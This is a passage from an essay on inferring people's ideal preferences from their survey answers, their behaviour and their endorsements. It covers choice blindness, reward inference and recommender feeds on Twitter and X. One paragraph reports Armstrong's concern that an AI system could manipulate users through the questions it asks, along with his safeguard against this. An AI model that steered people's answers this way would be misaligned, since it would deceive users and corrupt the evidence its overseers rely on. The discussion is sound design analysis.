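The economist Amartya Sen used a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, to show how much deprivation can affect what people report. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3 percent of the widows did, although widows were generally the more deprived group. Someone who took these answers at face value would have concluded that the widowers needed medical care more than the widows did.

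Adapting can also be sensible. A runner who injures her knee can come to love swimming without being deceived. Elster distinguished desires that people deliberately reshape from those that change without their noticing. He also pointed out that if someone is free either to do a thing or not to do it, necessity can't explain why they want to do it. The woman's lack of interest in studying would be much better evidence if she had a college place, the money to take it up and a family who didn't mind either way.

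### Defending choices that people never made

Daniel's answer may be wrong because other people have pushed it away from his desires. Answers can also be wrong because people base them on what they believe they have done. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) reviews experiments on this effect, which it calls choice blindness. Wu's experiment with swapped AI-written answers used the same basic method.

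In the original experiment, people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. People usually failed to notice the swap, and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. Some mentioned details that only that face had, such as earrings. The researchers found very few differences between these explanations and those people gave for their actual choices.

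The effect occurs with flavours as well as faces. At a supermarket stall, the researchers asked shoppers to compare two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the jars, and asked them to taste their favourite again and explain the choice. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed fewer than half.

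A later version of the face experiment tested whether the false feedback changed what people liked. Participants chose from the same pairs a second time, and many now preferred the face they had been tricked into defending. They picked their original choice again 93 percent of the time when there had been no trick, but only 56 percent of the time after a trick, which is close to chance.

Daniel presumably cares more about his faith than people care about a stranger's photograph, and nobody could use sleight of hand to persuade him that he had never been religious. But the effect also appeared in the experiments on moral and political attitudes that Wu cites.

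Agreement between a person's log and their endorsement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If Ruth believes she chose last night's clips, she may endorse them for that reason alone. If she disowns them despite believing she chose them, this tendency can't explain her answer, though a wish to sound respectable still could.

### Testing for pressure

The most direct test is to randomly assign some people to answer anonymously and others to give their names or answer in front of an interviewer. If 60 percent of those who give their names say they wish they didn't have an attraction, and only 40 percent of the anonymous group do, fear of being identified probably accounts for much of the difference. Equal percentages would be less informative, because some respondents may not believe that the form is anonymous, and Daniel believes that God can see his answers. The test can detect preference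 falsification but not pressure that people now apply to themselves.

#### Indirect questions

Indirect questioning gives people more protection. In a list experiment, half the sample sees four harmless statements and the other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I wish I weren't attracted to men." People report only how many are true of them. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second averages 2.4, about 30 percent of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement.

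The extra privacy makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose each half has 500 people and their counts have a standard deviation of 1. The margin of error on the 30 percent is then about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 if all 1,000 people answered a direct question. The method also gives an estimate only for the group, so an app can't use it to learn anything about Daniel in particular. And if he has internalised the pressure, he will count the statement as true.

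Another indirect method is to ask about somebody else, as in "What would most men in your position want?" People may say things about others that they wouldn't admit about themselves. But the studies of the true self suggest that their answers will partly reflect what they think is good. Daniel might describe what a virtuous man would want, and this would look like independent confirmation of his first answer.

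#### Imagining that nobody disapproved

A researcher can ask people to imagine that the pressure is gone. The researcher should separate other people's disapproval from the person's own belief that something is wrong, because either can be present without the other. The table gives plausible answers from the unwilling addict, the Sandra who wants to lose her aversion to heroin, and Daniel.

| Question | The addict | Sandra | Daniel |
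|---|---|---|---|
| Do you wish you didn't feel this way? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If nobody you know would ever mind, would you still wish it? | Yes, it's wrecking my health | No, there'd be no point | Yes, it would still be a sin |
| If you came to believe there was nothing wrong with the feeling, would you still wish it? | Yes, I'd still be ill | I never thought there was | No, I'd be relieved |

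Sandra's wish depends entirely on what her friends think, so it is poor evidence of what she would want without their influence. The addict's wish depends on neither disapproval nor a moral belief. Daniel's depends on a moral belief, but a researcher who had asked only the second question would have concluded that pressure did not affect it.

The third answer doesn't prove that pressure produced Daniel's wish either. Most of us would stop resisting a temptation to steal if we became convinced that stealing was fine, but our honesty is still our own. The researcher could follow up by asking how Daniel came to hold the belief, whether he has ever been able to question it safely, and what he would lose by giving it up. If he would lose his home for doubting it aloud, the fact that he has never doubted it is weak evidence that he would still hold it after free reflection.

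All these answers are predictions about circumstances respondents may never have experienced. Someone who has always lived among people who disapprove may be unable to picture life without them, or may picture only the loneliness of leaving.

#### Asking for reasons

"My father would never speak to me again" is a reason to hide an attraction, but hardly a reason to think one would be better without it. "I could never have a lasting relationship with a man" is a factual belief, which the researcher can correct. "I've prayed about this for ten years, and celibacy has brought me peace" is harder to dismiss, and an analyst who doesn't share Daniel's religion should be especially careful about dismissing it.

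The choice-blindness experiments show the limits of this test. People gave much the same kinds of reasons for choices they hadn't made as for choices they had, so a fluent explanation doesn't show that the preference is genuine. People may also have learned their explanations from a church, a political party or a wellness app. A hesitant answer in someone's own words may be more informative than a polished one, but a polished answer may also come from someone who is more articulate.

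The researcher also shouldn't offer a list of respectable reasons to tick. Johansson and colleagues describe a survey in which people named the most important thing in their lives. When they chose from a long list, 61.5 percent picked preparing their children for life. When they answered in their own words, only 4.6 percent said anything similar. The list may have reminded parents of something too obvious to mention, so neither figure is necessarily correct. Starting with an open question at least shows what comes to mind before the researcher suggests anything.

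#### Comparing people under different norms

Comparisons between groups can reveal pressure that individuals can't report. Suppose that in congregations that condemn attraction between men, 60 percent of the men who feel it wish they didn't, compared with 15 percent in congregations that accept it. Most men in the first group may sincerely deny that their congregation influences them, but the difference would be hard to explain if the congregations had no influence.

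Some of the difference could arise because men who have stopped wishing their attraction away leave the stricter congregations, which would widen the gap even if the teaching changed nobody's mind. Researchers could reduce this problem by following the same people as they change congregations, or as their own congregation changes its teaching. This would also test the prediction that an inverted preference fades when the threat does, though shame may last for years after someone has left. The corresponding test for adaptive preferences is to see whether people want something once they have a real chance to get it. If women like the one in the earlier example enroll once a college opens and their families accept it, their earlier contentment was poor evidence that they had no use for an education.

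Even a perfect comparison can't show which group's answers are distorted. Heroin users whose friends all use it may be less likely to want to stop than users whose friends disapprove. That difference wouldn't show that the wish to stop comes from pressure, since the friends who use heroin may be hiding its harms. An accepting congregation has norms too, and a man there who wanted to be celibate might find that hard to say. To decide which setting gives better evidence, the analyst has to ask where people have accurate information, know others who have chosen differently, and can change their minds without losing their families or homes.

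If Daniel could do all of that and still wished his attraction away, his answer would deserve much more weight. If he can't, the analyst should record both his answer and the reasons for doubting it, but shouldn't assume he endorses the attraction.

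## Working out how much the answer adds to behaviour

Ruth says she wants the novel to win, but her log shows ninety minutes of clips a night. Suppose an analyst has checked her answer for pressure and found little. The analyst still has to decide how much the answer should change the conclusion they would have drawn from the log alone. It should change very little if people often give that answer when it isn't true, or if whatever misleads an observer of Ruth's behaviour also misleads Ruth.

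### What behaviour can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't determine what they want. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. An observer can see only the policy, which is what the person does in every situation. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the person wants.

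At least four explanations therefore fit Ruth's log perfectly:

- She wants the clips and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants the novel and gives in to temptation every night.
- She wants nothing in particular and taps the next clip by reflex.
- She hates the clips and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.

The reflex and the perverse explanation both fit the log, though most people would dismiss them as silly. Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation favours the silly ones, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The reflex needs little more than a description of what Ruth does. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the ordinary one, since it only puts a minus sign in front of her wants and another in front of her planner. A sensible account would have to specify how much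 more tempting clips are at eleven than at lunchtime, and how much worse she is when tired. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that this detail makes sensible accounts more complex than silly ones.

They also give an example in which both explanations are sensible. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Only one hand can beat hers, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one better hand. The two motives are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. We could learn more by watching her play when she knew his cards, but only because we already assume a good deal about how people pursue money and love.

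More data helps an analyst who assumes that people choose well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even with this assumption, behaviour alone doesn't determine rewards, but experiments that change people's circumstances may narrow them down. Without an assumption about how well people choose, experiments don't solve the problem, because an analyst can always attribute the new behaviour to the planner.

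*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) uses a model to show how the ambiguity arises in a feed. The user's reflective side gets something out of the content for the first 1/(1 − q) steps of a session, on average. After that, only impulse keeps them there, for another p/(1 − p) steps on average. Suppose that each reflective step leaves the user 1 unit better off and each impulsive step leaves them 1 unit worse off. With q = 0.9 and p = 0, the average session lasts ten steps and leaves the user 10 units better off. With q = 0.5 and p = 8/9, it also lasts ten steps (2 + 8) but leaves them 6 units worse off.

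Asking Ruth doesn't by itself get around the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour. She might say "I'd rather be reading" because she wants to read, or because she wants clips and has a planner that makes her say respectable things. Her answer becomes evidence only if the analyst assumes some connection between what people say and what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, a belief that observation can't supply about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong gives "stated regret is accurate" as an example and suggests extending it to other things people say.

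Lyngs and colleagues describe this approach as handing responsibility for the assumption back to the user. The designer keeps some of that responsibility, because the designer still decides which statements to collect and what to do when they conflict.

### Counting something as a bias only if the person disowns it

Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes a way for an AI system to use what people say about their own preferences. The system starts with a person's revealed preferences and corrects them for bias, but something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. A person can disown a factor that influences their decisions, such as prejudice, or want their decisions to have a property that is missing, such as consistency over time.

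Suppose 50 of Ruth's 90 minutes come from clips that started automatically, and she rejects autoplay's influence on her but not her taste for cookery. The system would subtract the 50 minutes and estimate that she wants about 40. If a colleague with the same log says he likes how autoplay keeps him watching, the system would subtract nothing. An economist might call both of them biased, but only Ruth is biased under this model, because she rejects the influence and he doesn't.

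People can also disown their own corrections, so Armstrong allows for preferences about meta-preferences, and for another level above those. Many people would endorse the rule about irrelevant alternatives from the lottery experiments, under which a choice between two things must not depend on what else is on offer. But a guest might take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If the largest slice were already gone, the guest would leave that slice and take a smaller one. This breaks the rule, so a system that stopped at meta-preferences would treat the guest's politeness as a bias, even though most people would side with the guest.

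When preferences at different levels conflict, Armstrong gives priority to the higher-level one. He chose this rule for simplicity and admits that it isn't clear how to weigh the levels against each other. The rule is open to Watson's objection to second-order desires. It also lets a faint wish to be bookish override a love of clips, so Armstrong later proposed weighting preferences by their strength.

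*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that people are unreliable at this kind of reasoning and often say things that would be disastrous if an AI system acted on them. In the discussion below the post, its author adds that people sometimes give foolish answers to protect their self-image. If answers do get worse as the questions become more abstract, a rule that settles conflicts in favour of the highest level gives the most authority to the least reliable answers.

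Armstrong himself worries about who chooses the questions. To stop the system from manipulating people, he suggests having it use data it can't influence, such as their behaviour over the past year, to estimate what they wanted then. But people rarely state their meta-preferences unprompted, so the system might have to consider what they would have endorsed if someone had asked. The choice of questions could then decide the result. Ruth might say no to both "Should autoplay decide when you go to bed?" and "Should a timetable decide how you spend your evenings?" The system would count her late nights as a bias if it asked only about autoplay, and her lunchtime plans as a bias if it asked only about timetables.

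### Two readings of one preference

We can treat Ruth's behaviour and her answer as two imperfect readings of the same thing, such as the number of minutes of clips she would ideally watch each night:

- behaviour = ideal preference + bias in behaviour + noise
- answer = ideal preference + bias in answers + noise

A bias pushes every reading in the same direction, as autoplay does to Ruth's viewing and embarrassment might do to her answers. Noise varies from one occasion to the next and averages out. Suppose that over many nights Ruth watches for 90 minutes on average, and that when the app asks how long she would want to watch, her answers average 20 minutes. Subtracting one average from the other removes her ideal preference and leaves a 70-minute difference between the two biases, which many combinations of biases could produce.

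| If her ideal is | Bias in behaviour | Bias in answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | +90 | +20 |
| 20 minutes | +70 | 0 |
| 55 minutes | +35 | −35 |
| 90 minutes | 0 | −70 |

Another year of data would measure the gap more precisely, but it would not be evidence for any row over the others. Taking the midpoint assumes that the two biases are equal and opposite, so it is not a neutral choice.

A third reading doesn't solve this unless the analyst knows something about its bias. Suppose the app turns off autoplay for a month and Ruth's viewing settles at 40 minutes. If that figure is unbiased, her behaviour was 50 minutes too high and her answers were 20 too low. But boredom with a less convenient app may have reduced her viewing below her ideal, which leaves three readings and four unknowns (her ideal and the bias in each reading). Scientists who compare measurements of ocean currents have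 the same problem. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) describes triple collocation, which uses three data sets to estimate the noise in each. This technique can correct for bias only by taking one of the three as the reference.

For endorsement questions, the researcher's chosen account of ideal preference may supply the reference. If the target is the desire Ruth identifies with, we can reasonably assume that a sincere and careful answer has little bias. If the target is what a fully informed Ruth would want her to want, that assumption isn't safe, as Railton's thirsty traveller shows. Lyngs and colleagues' fictional ethicist suggests looking to similar users with more experience of life. Teachers who have spent a year on each kind of evening could provide a useful check if their ideals resemble Ruth's.

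#### Choosing an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, made this kind of assumption explicit in a study of Twitter. They treated whether a user values a tweet as a hidden yes or no, and used clicking "See less often" as an anchor. They assumed that users hardly ever value a tweet on which they click it, and that once they have clicked it, their other actions give no further evidence about whether they value the tweet. With these and a few other assumptions, a model trained on data from millions of users could estimate how strongly every other action indicates value. It ranked retweets above replies, and replies above clicks.

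Milli and colleagues say that the anchor helps define "value". Endorsement answers could do the same. A designer could assume that people ideally don't want what they disown, and let the model learn which viewing patterns go with disowning. This would be a practical way to extend a few thousand answers to millions of users. But it assumes the answers are right, so the designer couldn't use the model to test that.

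*Recommendation and Temptation (2024)* uses behaviour and direct feedback together to separate how much an item enriches people from how much it tempts them. The feedback covers what people could be doing elsewhere as well as items on the platform. Ruth's answer about clips would be much less useful to such a system without an answer about the novel as well.

The two-reading model also assumes there is only one preference to measure. *Mend the Measurement Gap (2026)* describes a recommender for short videos that instead uses separate hidden quantities for how much people consume, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative, because a single quantity would average signals that mean different things. If Ruth's log mostly reflects what she finds fun and her answer mostly reflects what she finds worthwhile, their average describes neither.

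#### What a biased answer is still good for

An answer with an unknown bias can still show how people differ. If everyone understates their ideal viewing by 30 minutes, the person who says 60 minutes still wants more than the person who says 20. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea. In a hypothetical example, job-seekers are asked how likely they would be to accept various jobs. Someone who says 90 percent to every job differs from someone who says 90 percent when the wage is high and 10 percent otherwise, even if both exaggerate. The method uses such answers to sort people into types, then compares the actual choices of people of the same type.

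One test of combining such answers with behaviour used a survey that asked older Americans how likely they were to be working in two years if their health were good, and if it were poor. Taken at face value, their answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people later did were smaller, and the combined estimates were close to the behavioural ones. In this case, the answers added little to the evidence from behaviour and would have been misleading alone.

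However, Méango and colleagues wanted to predict what people would do, so they could measure how wrong the answers were by looking at actual choices. Nobody can observe Ruth's ideal preference two years later and compare it with what she said.

### How much one answer should change the estimate

Some preferences are closer to yes or no, such as whether a smoker ideally wants to quit. Suppose half of a group of smokers ideally want to quit, and 95 percent of that half say so when asked. How much we learn from a "yes" depends on how many of the other half also say yes.

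Suppose 95 percent of smokers who ideally want to quit say they want to, and 10 percent of the others say the same. Out of 100 smokers of each kind, there are 95 true yeses and 10 false ones, so a smoker who says yes has a 95/105, or 90 percent, chance of ideally wanting to quit. If 60 percent of the others say yes, perhaps because everyone knows what a smoker is supposed to say, the chance falls to 95/155, or 61 percent. The smokers who ideally want to quit answer the same way in both cases, so a survey that is good at getting them to say so may still produce yeses that are nearly worthless as evidence.

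A "no" remains informative even when people feel pressure to say yes. If 60 percent of smokers who don't ideally want to quit say yes anyway, a smoker who says no has only an 11 percent chance (5/45) of ideally wanting to quit. An app that asks people about habits with a bad reputation should therefore give more weight to answers that defend the habit than to answers that reject it.

The prior odds matter as well, and a survey doesn't measure them directly. In the national survey mentioned earlier, 67.7 percent of American adults who smoked said they wanted to quit. If 95 percent of those who ideally want to quit say so, and 10 percent of the others do too, about 68 percent of smokers must ideally want to quit. If 60 percent of the others say so instead, the same survey result implies that only 22 percent of smokers ideally want to quit. In that case, a smoker who said yes would have only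 a 31 percent chance of ideally wanting to quit.

The rate of false yeses is therefore the most important number to estimate, although no one can measure it directly. Researchers can estimate it roughly by using control items or by comparing named with anonymous answers. If they can do neither, they should report the result for several plausible rates, because a conclusion that holds at both 10 and 40 percent deserves much more confidence than one that holds only at 10 percent.

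### When two pieces of evidence are independent

Suppose 60 percent of smokers who ideally want to quit tried to last year, as did 20 percent of the others, some of them only to please a spouse. Starting from even odds, knowing that a smoker tried raises the probability that they ideally want to quit to 75 percent (60/80). We can combine this with a "yes" by multiplying the rates if, within each group, smokers who tried are as likely to say yes as those who didn't. With the higher rate of false yeses, 57 of every 100 who ideally want to quit would then have tried and also say yes (0.6 × 0.95), compared with 12 of every 100 others (0.2 × 0.6), which raises the probability to 83 percent (57/69).

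Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if, given that a hypothesis is true, one result doesn't change the probability of the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions* sets out. Among smokers who ideally want to quit, those who tried must be as likely to say yes as those who didn't, and the same must hold among smokers who don't ideally want to. Across the whole group, answers and attempts should still be related, because both depend on what people want.

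Now suppose that people answer partly by looking at their own record. Anyone who tried to quit last year thinks, "I must want to, I tried," and says yes. The overall rates can stay at 95 and 60 percent if those who didn't try say yes less often. Then all 60 people who want to quit and tried say yes, as do all 20 of the others who tried. The probability that someone who tried and says yes wants to quit is 60/80, or 75 percent, so the answer adds nothing to what the attempt had already shown. For those who haven't tried, a "yes" still raises the probability from 33 to 47 percent.

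Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they judge a new test against an imperfect one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests (2022)* warns that two tests generally can't be assumed to be independent, because they may use the same type of sample or measure the same quantity. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies (2016)* cites work showing that models that assume different kinds of dependence can fit the same data equally well but imply different accuracies. It is better to calculate the full range of results the data allow, then narrow it with assumptions one is prepared to defend.

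For the smokers, if we assume nothing about dependence, an attempt and a "yes" together imply a probability between 73 and 100 percent. If we assume only that people who tried are at least as likely to say yes as similar people who didn't, the range narrows to between 74 and 83 percent. The 83 percent from multiplying is therefore about the highest probability an analyst could hope for.

### Combining two noisy readings

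For a quantity such as Ruth's ideal number of minutes, physicists have worked out the equivalent calculation. Suppose the analyst has removed any bias. Let b be the standard deviation of the error in behaviour, which is roughly its typical size, s that of the error in the stated answer, and r the correlation between the two errors. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives the error variance of the best weighted average:

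V = b²s²(1 − r²) / (b² + s² − 2rbs)

A smaller V means a more accurate estimate. The table compares a case in which the two readings are equally accurate with one in which behaviour is twice as noisy as the answer.

| Correlation between the errors | V when b = 1 and s = 1 | V when b = 2 and s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

When the readings are equally accurate and their errors are independent, asking Ruth halves the error variance. If each reading is typically wrong by 30 minutes, the combination is typically wrong by about 21 minutes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the combination is typically wrong by about 28 minutes, so her answer adds very little.

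When behaviour is twice as noisy as the answer and the correlation is 0.5, V is 1, the error variance of the answer alone. Behaviour adds nothing, so the best estimate gives it no weight. If the answer were instead twice as noisy as behaviour, with the same correlation, the analyst could ignore the answer without losing accuracy. In general, the noisier reading adds nothing when r equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger.

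In the last entry in the table, the estimate improves as the errors become more closely related, because a strong correlation lets the analyst use one reading to correct the other. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (Valassi and Chierici, 2013) gives an example with readings of 99 and 101, errors of 4 and 8, and a correlation of 0.875. The best estimate is 98, lower than either reading. The errors tend to go in the same direction and to be larger in the noisier reading. Since the noisier reading is the higher one, both are probably too high.

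It would be unwise to give Ruth's behaviour a negative weight. With b = 2, s = 1 and r = 0.8, the best estimate multiplies her answer by 1.33 and subtracts a third of her behaviour. If the true correlation were zero, this estimate would have an error variance of about 2.2, more than twice that of her answer alone. Valassi and Chierici warn that researchers need to assess the correlation with extreme care when weights turn negative, and that assuming a perfect correlation isn't as cautious as it appears. Physicists can often trace shared errors to a known source, such as a theory that both experiments rely on. A designer who is guessing at r should ignore the noisier reading instead of giving it a negative weight.

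### Why the errors go together, and how to find out

Behaviour and answers can be wrong together for several reasons:

- **Shared false beliefs.** If Callum, the lapsed vegetarian, is wrong about why he was tired, the same mistake distorts what he eats and what he says he should eat.
- **Answers inferred from conduct.** People who don't know what they want may work it out from what they have done, as in the choice-blindness experiments. Whatever pushed their behaviour off course then affects their answers too.
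- **The same moment.** An app that asks Ruth at eleven, in the middle of a clip, collects an answer affected by the temptation that is also affecting her viewing.
- **The same surroundings.** Friends who all use heroin make it easier to take and harder to disown.

Errors can also go in opposite directions. If Ruth feels guilty after an unusually long night of clips and gives an unusually strict answer the next day, her behaviour overstates how much she wants the clips and her answer understates it. The average of the two is then more accurate than it would be if the errors were independent. For two equally accurate readings whose errors have a correlation of −0.5, V falls to 0.25.

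A high correlation between people's answers and their behaviour could mean that both are accurate or that both are wrong in the same way, so it doesn't measure how much the answers add. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change one possible source of error and see whether the answers, the behaviour or both change.

To test for a false belief, the researcher can correct it for a random half of the sample. If a free blood test and iron tablets change both what people like Callum eat and what they say they want to eat, the belief was affecting both. If only the answers change, their eating may depend on something else, such as habit.

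To test whether people infer their answers from their conduct, the app could show half its users their viewing log before the endorsement question and the other half afterwards. If heavy viewers who see the log first are more likely to say that they want to watch a lot, they are probably inferring their preferences from their behaviour. If they are less likely to say so, the log may be making them feel guilty. A stronger test would turn off autoplay for a random half of users for two weeks and then ask everyone. If the users without autoplay watched less and were also less likely to say that they want to watch a lot, that would suggest that they infer their answers from their conduct, though some might have discovered that they liked going to bed earlier. Asking for reasons would help to separate these explanations. So would turning autoplay back on and asking again a month later, because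 people who had made that discovery should still want to watch less even if their viewing had gone back up.

The effect of timing is easier to test. The app can ask the question at random times and check whether answers given during a session match that night's viewing more closely than answers given at lunchtime. If they do, the lunchtime answers probably add more to what the log already shows, even if they are slightly noisier.

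#### Using a third measure

Nutrition researchers often use the method of triads to estimate how accurate measures of diet are when true intake is unknown. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, the method takes three measures of what people eat, often a questionnaire, a record of the past day's meals and a biological marker. It assumes that their errors are independent, so any two measures correlate only because both reflect true intake. The correlation between two measures is then the product of their separate correlations with true intake, and the correlations between the three pairs are enough to calculate each measure's correlation with true intake.

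Suppose an app has viewing logs, endorsement answers and a record of who kept a lock for six weeks, all scored so that a higher number means wanting the novel more. Across users, viewing correlates with answers at 0.3 and with keeping the lock at 0.4, and answers correlate with keeping the lock at 0.6. The estimated correlation of the answers with people's ideal preferences is √(0.3 × 0.6 / 0.4), or 0.67. For viewing, it is √(0.3 × 0.4 / 0.6), or 0.45, so the answers look like a considerably better measure of ideal preferences than viewing.

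But some people may both give the answer they think the designers want and keep the lock to please them. If that accounts for 0.2 of the 0.6, the correct figure is 0.4 and both estimates become 0.55, which means the answers' advantage came entirely from an error they shared with the lock.

Similar doubts apply to *Validity of self-reported sleep duration in the Cancer Prevention Study–3*, which applied the method to survey answers, a sleep diary and a worn sensor. The survey and the diary both depend on what people believe about their sleep, so someone who mistakes lying awake for sleeping will overstate how long they slept in both.

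The method sometimes produces impossible results, which show that its assumptions have failed. If answers and lock-keeping had correlated at 0.8, the estimated correlation between keeping the lock and the truth would have been 1.03, and no correlation can exceed 1. However, plausible results do not guarantee that the errors are independent. The best third measure for Ruth's app would be one that neither temptation at eleven nor a wish to please the designers could easily affect, such as whether she renews her library card when nobody is asking.

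## Letting an AI system act on the answers

Suppose Ruth's app combines her answer with her log and estimates a 75 percent chance that she would ideally see no clips on school nights. Whether it should hide them also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose hiding the clips leaves her 2 units better off if she would ideally see none, and 8 units worse off if she wouldn't, because clips are the only thing that relaxes her after work. If the app hides them without asking, she loses half a unit on average (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 8). If it asks first and hides them only if she agrees, she gains 1.3 units on average (0.75 × 2 − 0.2), assuming that the interruption leaves her 0.2 units worse off and that her reply is accurate. Her original answer can therefore be strong enough evidence for the app to ask about hiding the clips, but too weak for it to hide them without asking.

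### Four ways to use an answer

Designers have at least four options, and they can combine them.

- **Train a ranking model on the answers.** The app asks some users about some clips, trains a model to predict what they would say, and ranks everybody's clips partly by the predictions. The answers then also affect the feeds of people who never answer surveys. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use surveys about individual posts in this way and that doing so can improve user retention. But such answers are much rarer than clicks. Kim and colleagues add that nobody can answer a question about every post, and that answers about particular posts are hard to generalise.
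- **Constrain a model trained on behaviour.** Ruth's viewing decides which cookery clips she sees, and her answer sets a limit of, say, 30 minutes on school nights. Her behaviour is probably a good guide to which clips she enjoys, even if it's a poor guide to how many she wants to watch. The designers can also remove a limit without retraining anything. But they have to turn her answer into a number, and the limit doesn't help her choose what to do instead.
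- **Instruct an agent directly.** Ruth writes "Novel first on school nights, except after parents' evenings", and an AI agent, a system that takes actions on her behalf, carries it out. Written instructions can include exceptions, and she can reread and change them. Compass, the browser extension for YouTube Shorts, works partly like this. Brown favours recommenders that users can control and that explain themselves, because an opaque one may mislead people about who they are. Ruth might see a feed full of quarrels and conclude that she must be a quarrelsome person.
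- **Trigger a check.** When her behaviour and her answer diverge, the app asks her what she wants to do. This suits weak evidence, since an unnecessary check wastes only a few seconds. It also tends to happen at eleven at night, when temptation is most likely to affect her reply.

### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

Most of the evidence on the first option comes from social media. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users. (Milli also led the earlier study that treated "See less often" as an anchor.) For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from the personalised timeline, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them others like it.

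The engagement algorithm picked tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24) than the most recent tweets did. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less (−0.18).

The researchers then simulated a third timeline. They gave each of a user's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it, and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and political hostility than the engagement timeline, and more happiness.

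However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side and tweets by opponents. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The two timelines also didn't differ significantly in how they made people feel about either side. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make feeds more pleasant while showing people more of what they already agree with.

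A better question might not solve this. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, many users would endorse it, and a designer would need some other reason to reduce it. The researchers also tried breaking ties in the ranking in favour of less hostile posts. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the user's own side, but the preference for civility came from the researchers.

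Nobody used the third timeline, and it drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. Civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce in that pool. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might find more that users would welcome.

#### Values and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the same platform after it became X. In September and October 2024, 715 Americans reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with how often each value appeared in posts from accounts that person followed, and with how strongly the algorithm favoured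 posts expressing it.

People's values correlated at 0.30 with the posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with what the algorithm favoured. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was −0.20 and 0.04 respectively. The evidence that feeds favour posts at odds with users' values is therefore strongest for Democrats, and even for them the relationship is fairly weak.

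The researchers also looked at how people engaged with posts over the following day. The table gives the average correlation between people's values and those of the posts they engaged with.

| Type of engagement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Favouriting | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts, but they haven't tested this causally. They could label the values in only 961 engagements from 149 people, so if 6.8 percent of those were replies, the last row is based on about 65 replies.

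X's feed has also changed since then. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who confirmed that the algorithm used to favour replies. He said that X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this had cut posts designed to enrage people by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X reduced the problem by changing which behaviour it favoured, without surveying users. Designers should try this before assuming they need a survey, because reposts and favourites already seem to reflect people's values reasonably well.

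Neither study included an endorsement question in the strict sense. Someone who says they want to see more tweets like this one is stating a first-order preference, and they could want angry tweets while wishing they didn't. The questions about values were broader still. A nurse who values caring above everything may want a feed that has nothing to do with it. A stricter question would refer to the behaviour: "You replied to this post. Do you want posts like it to draw you in?"

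#### Letting users set the weights

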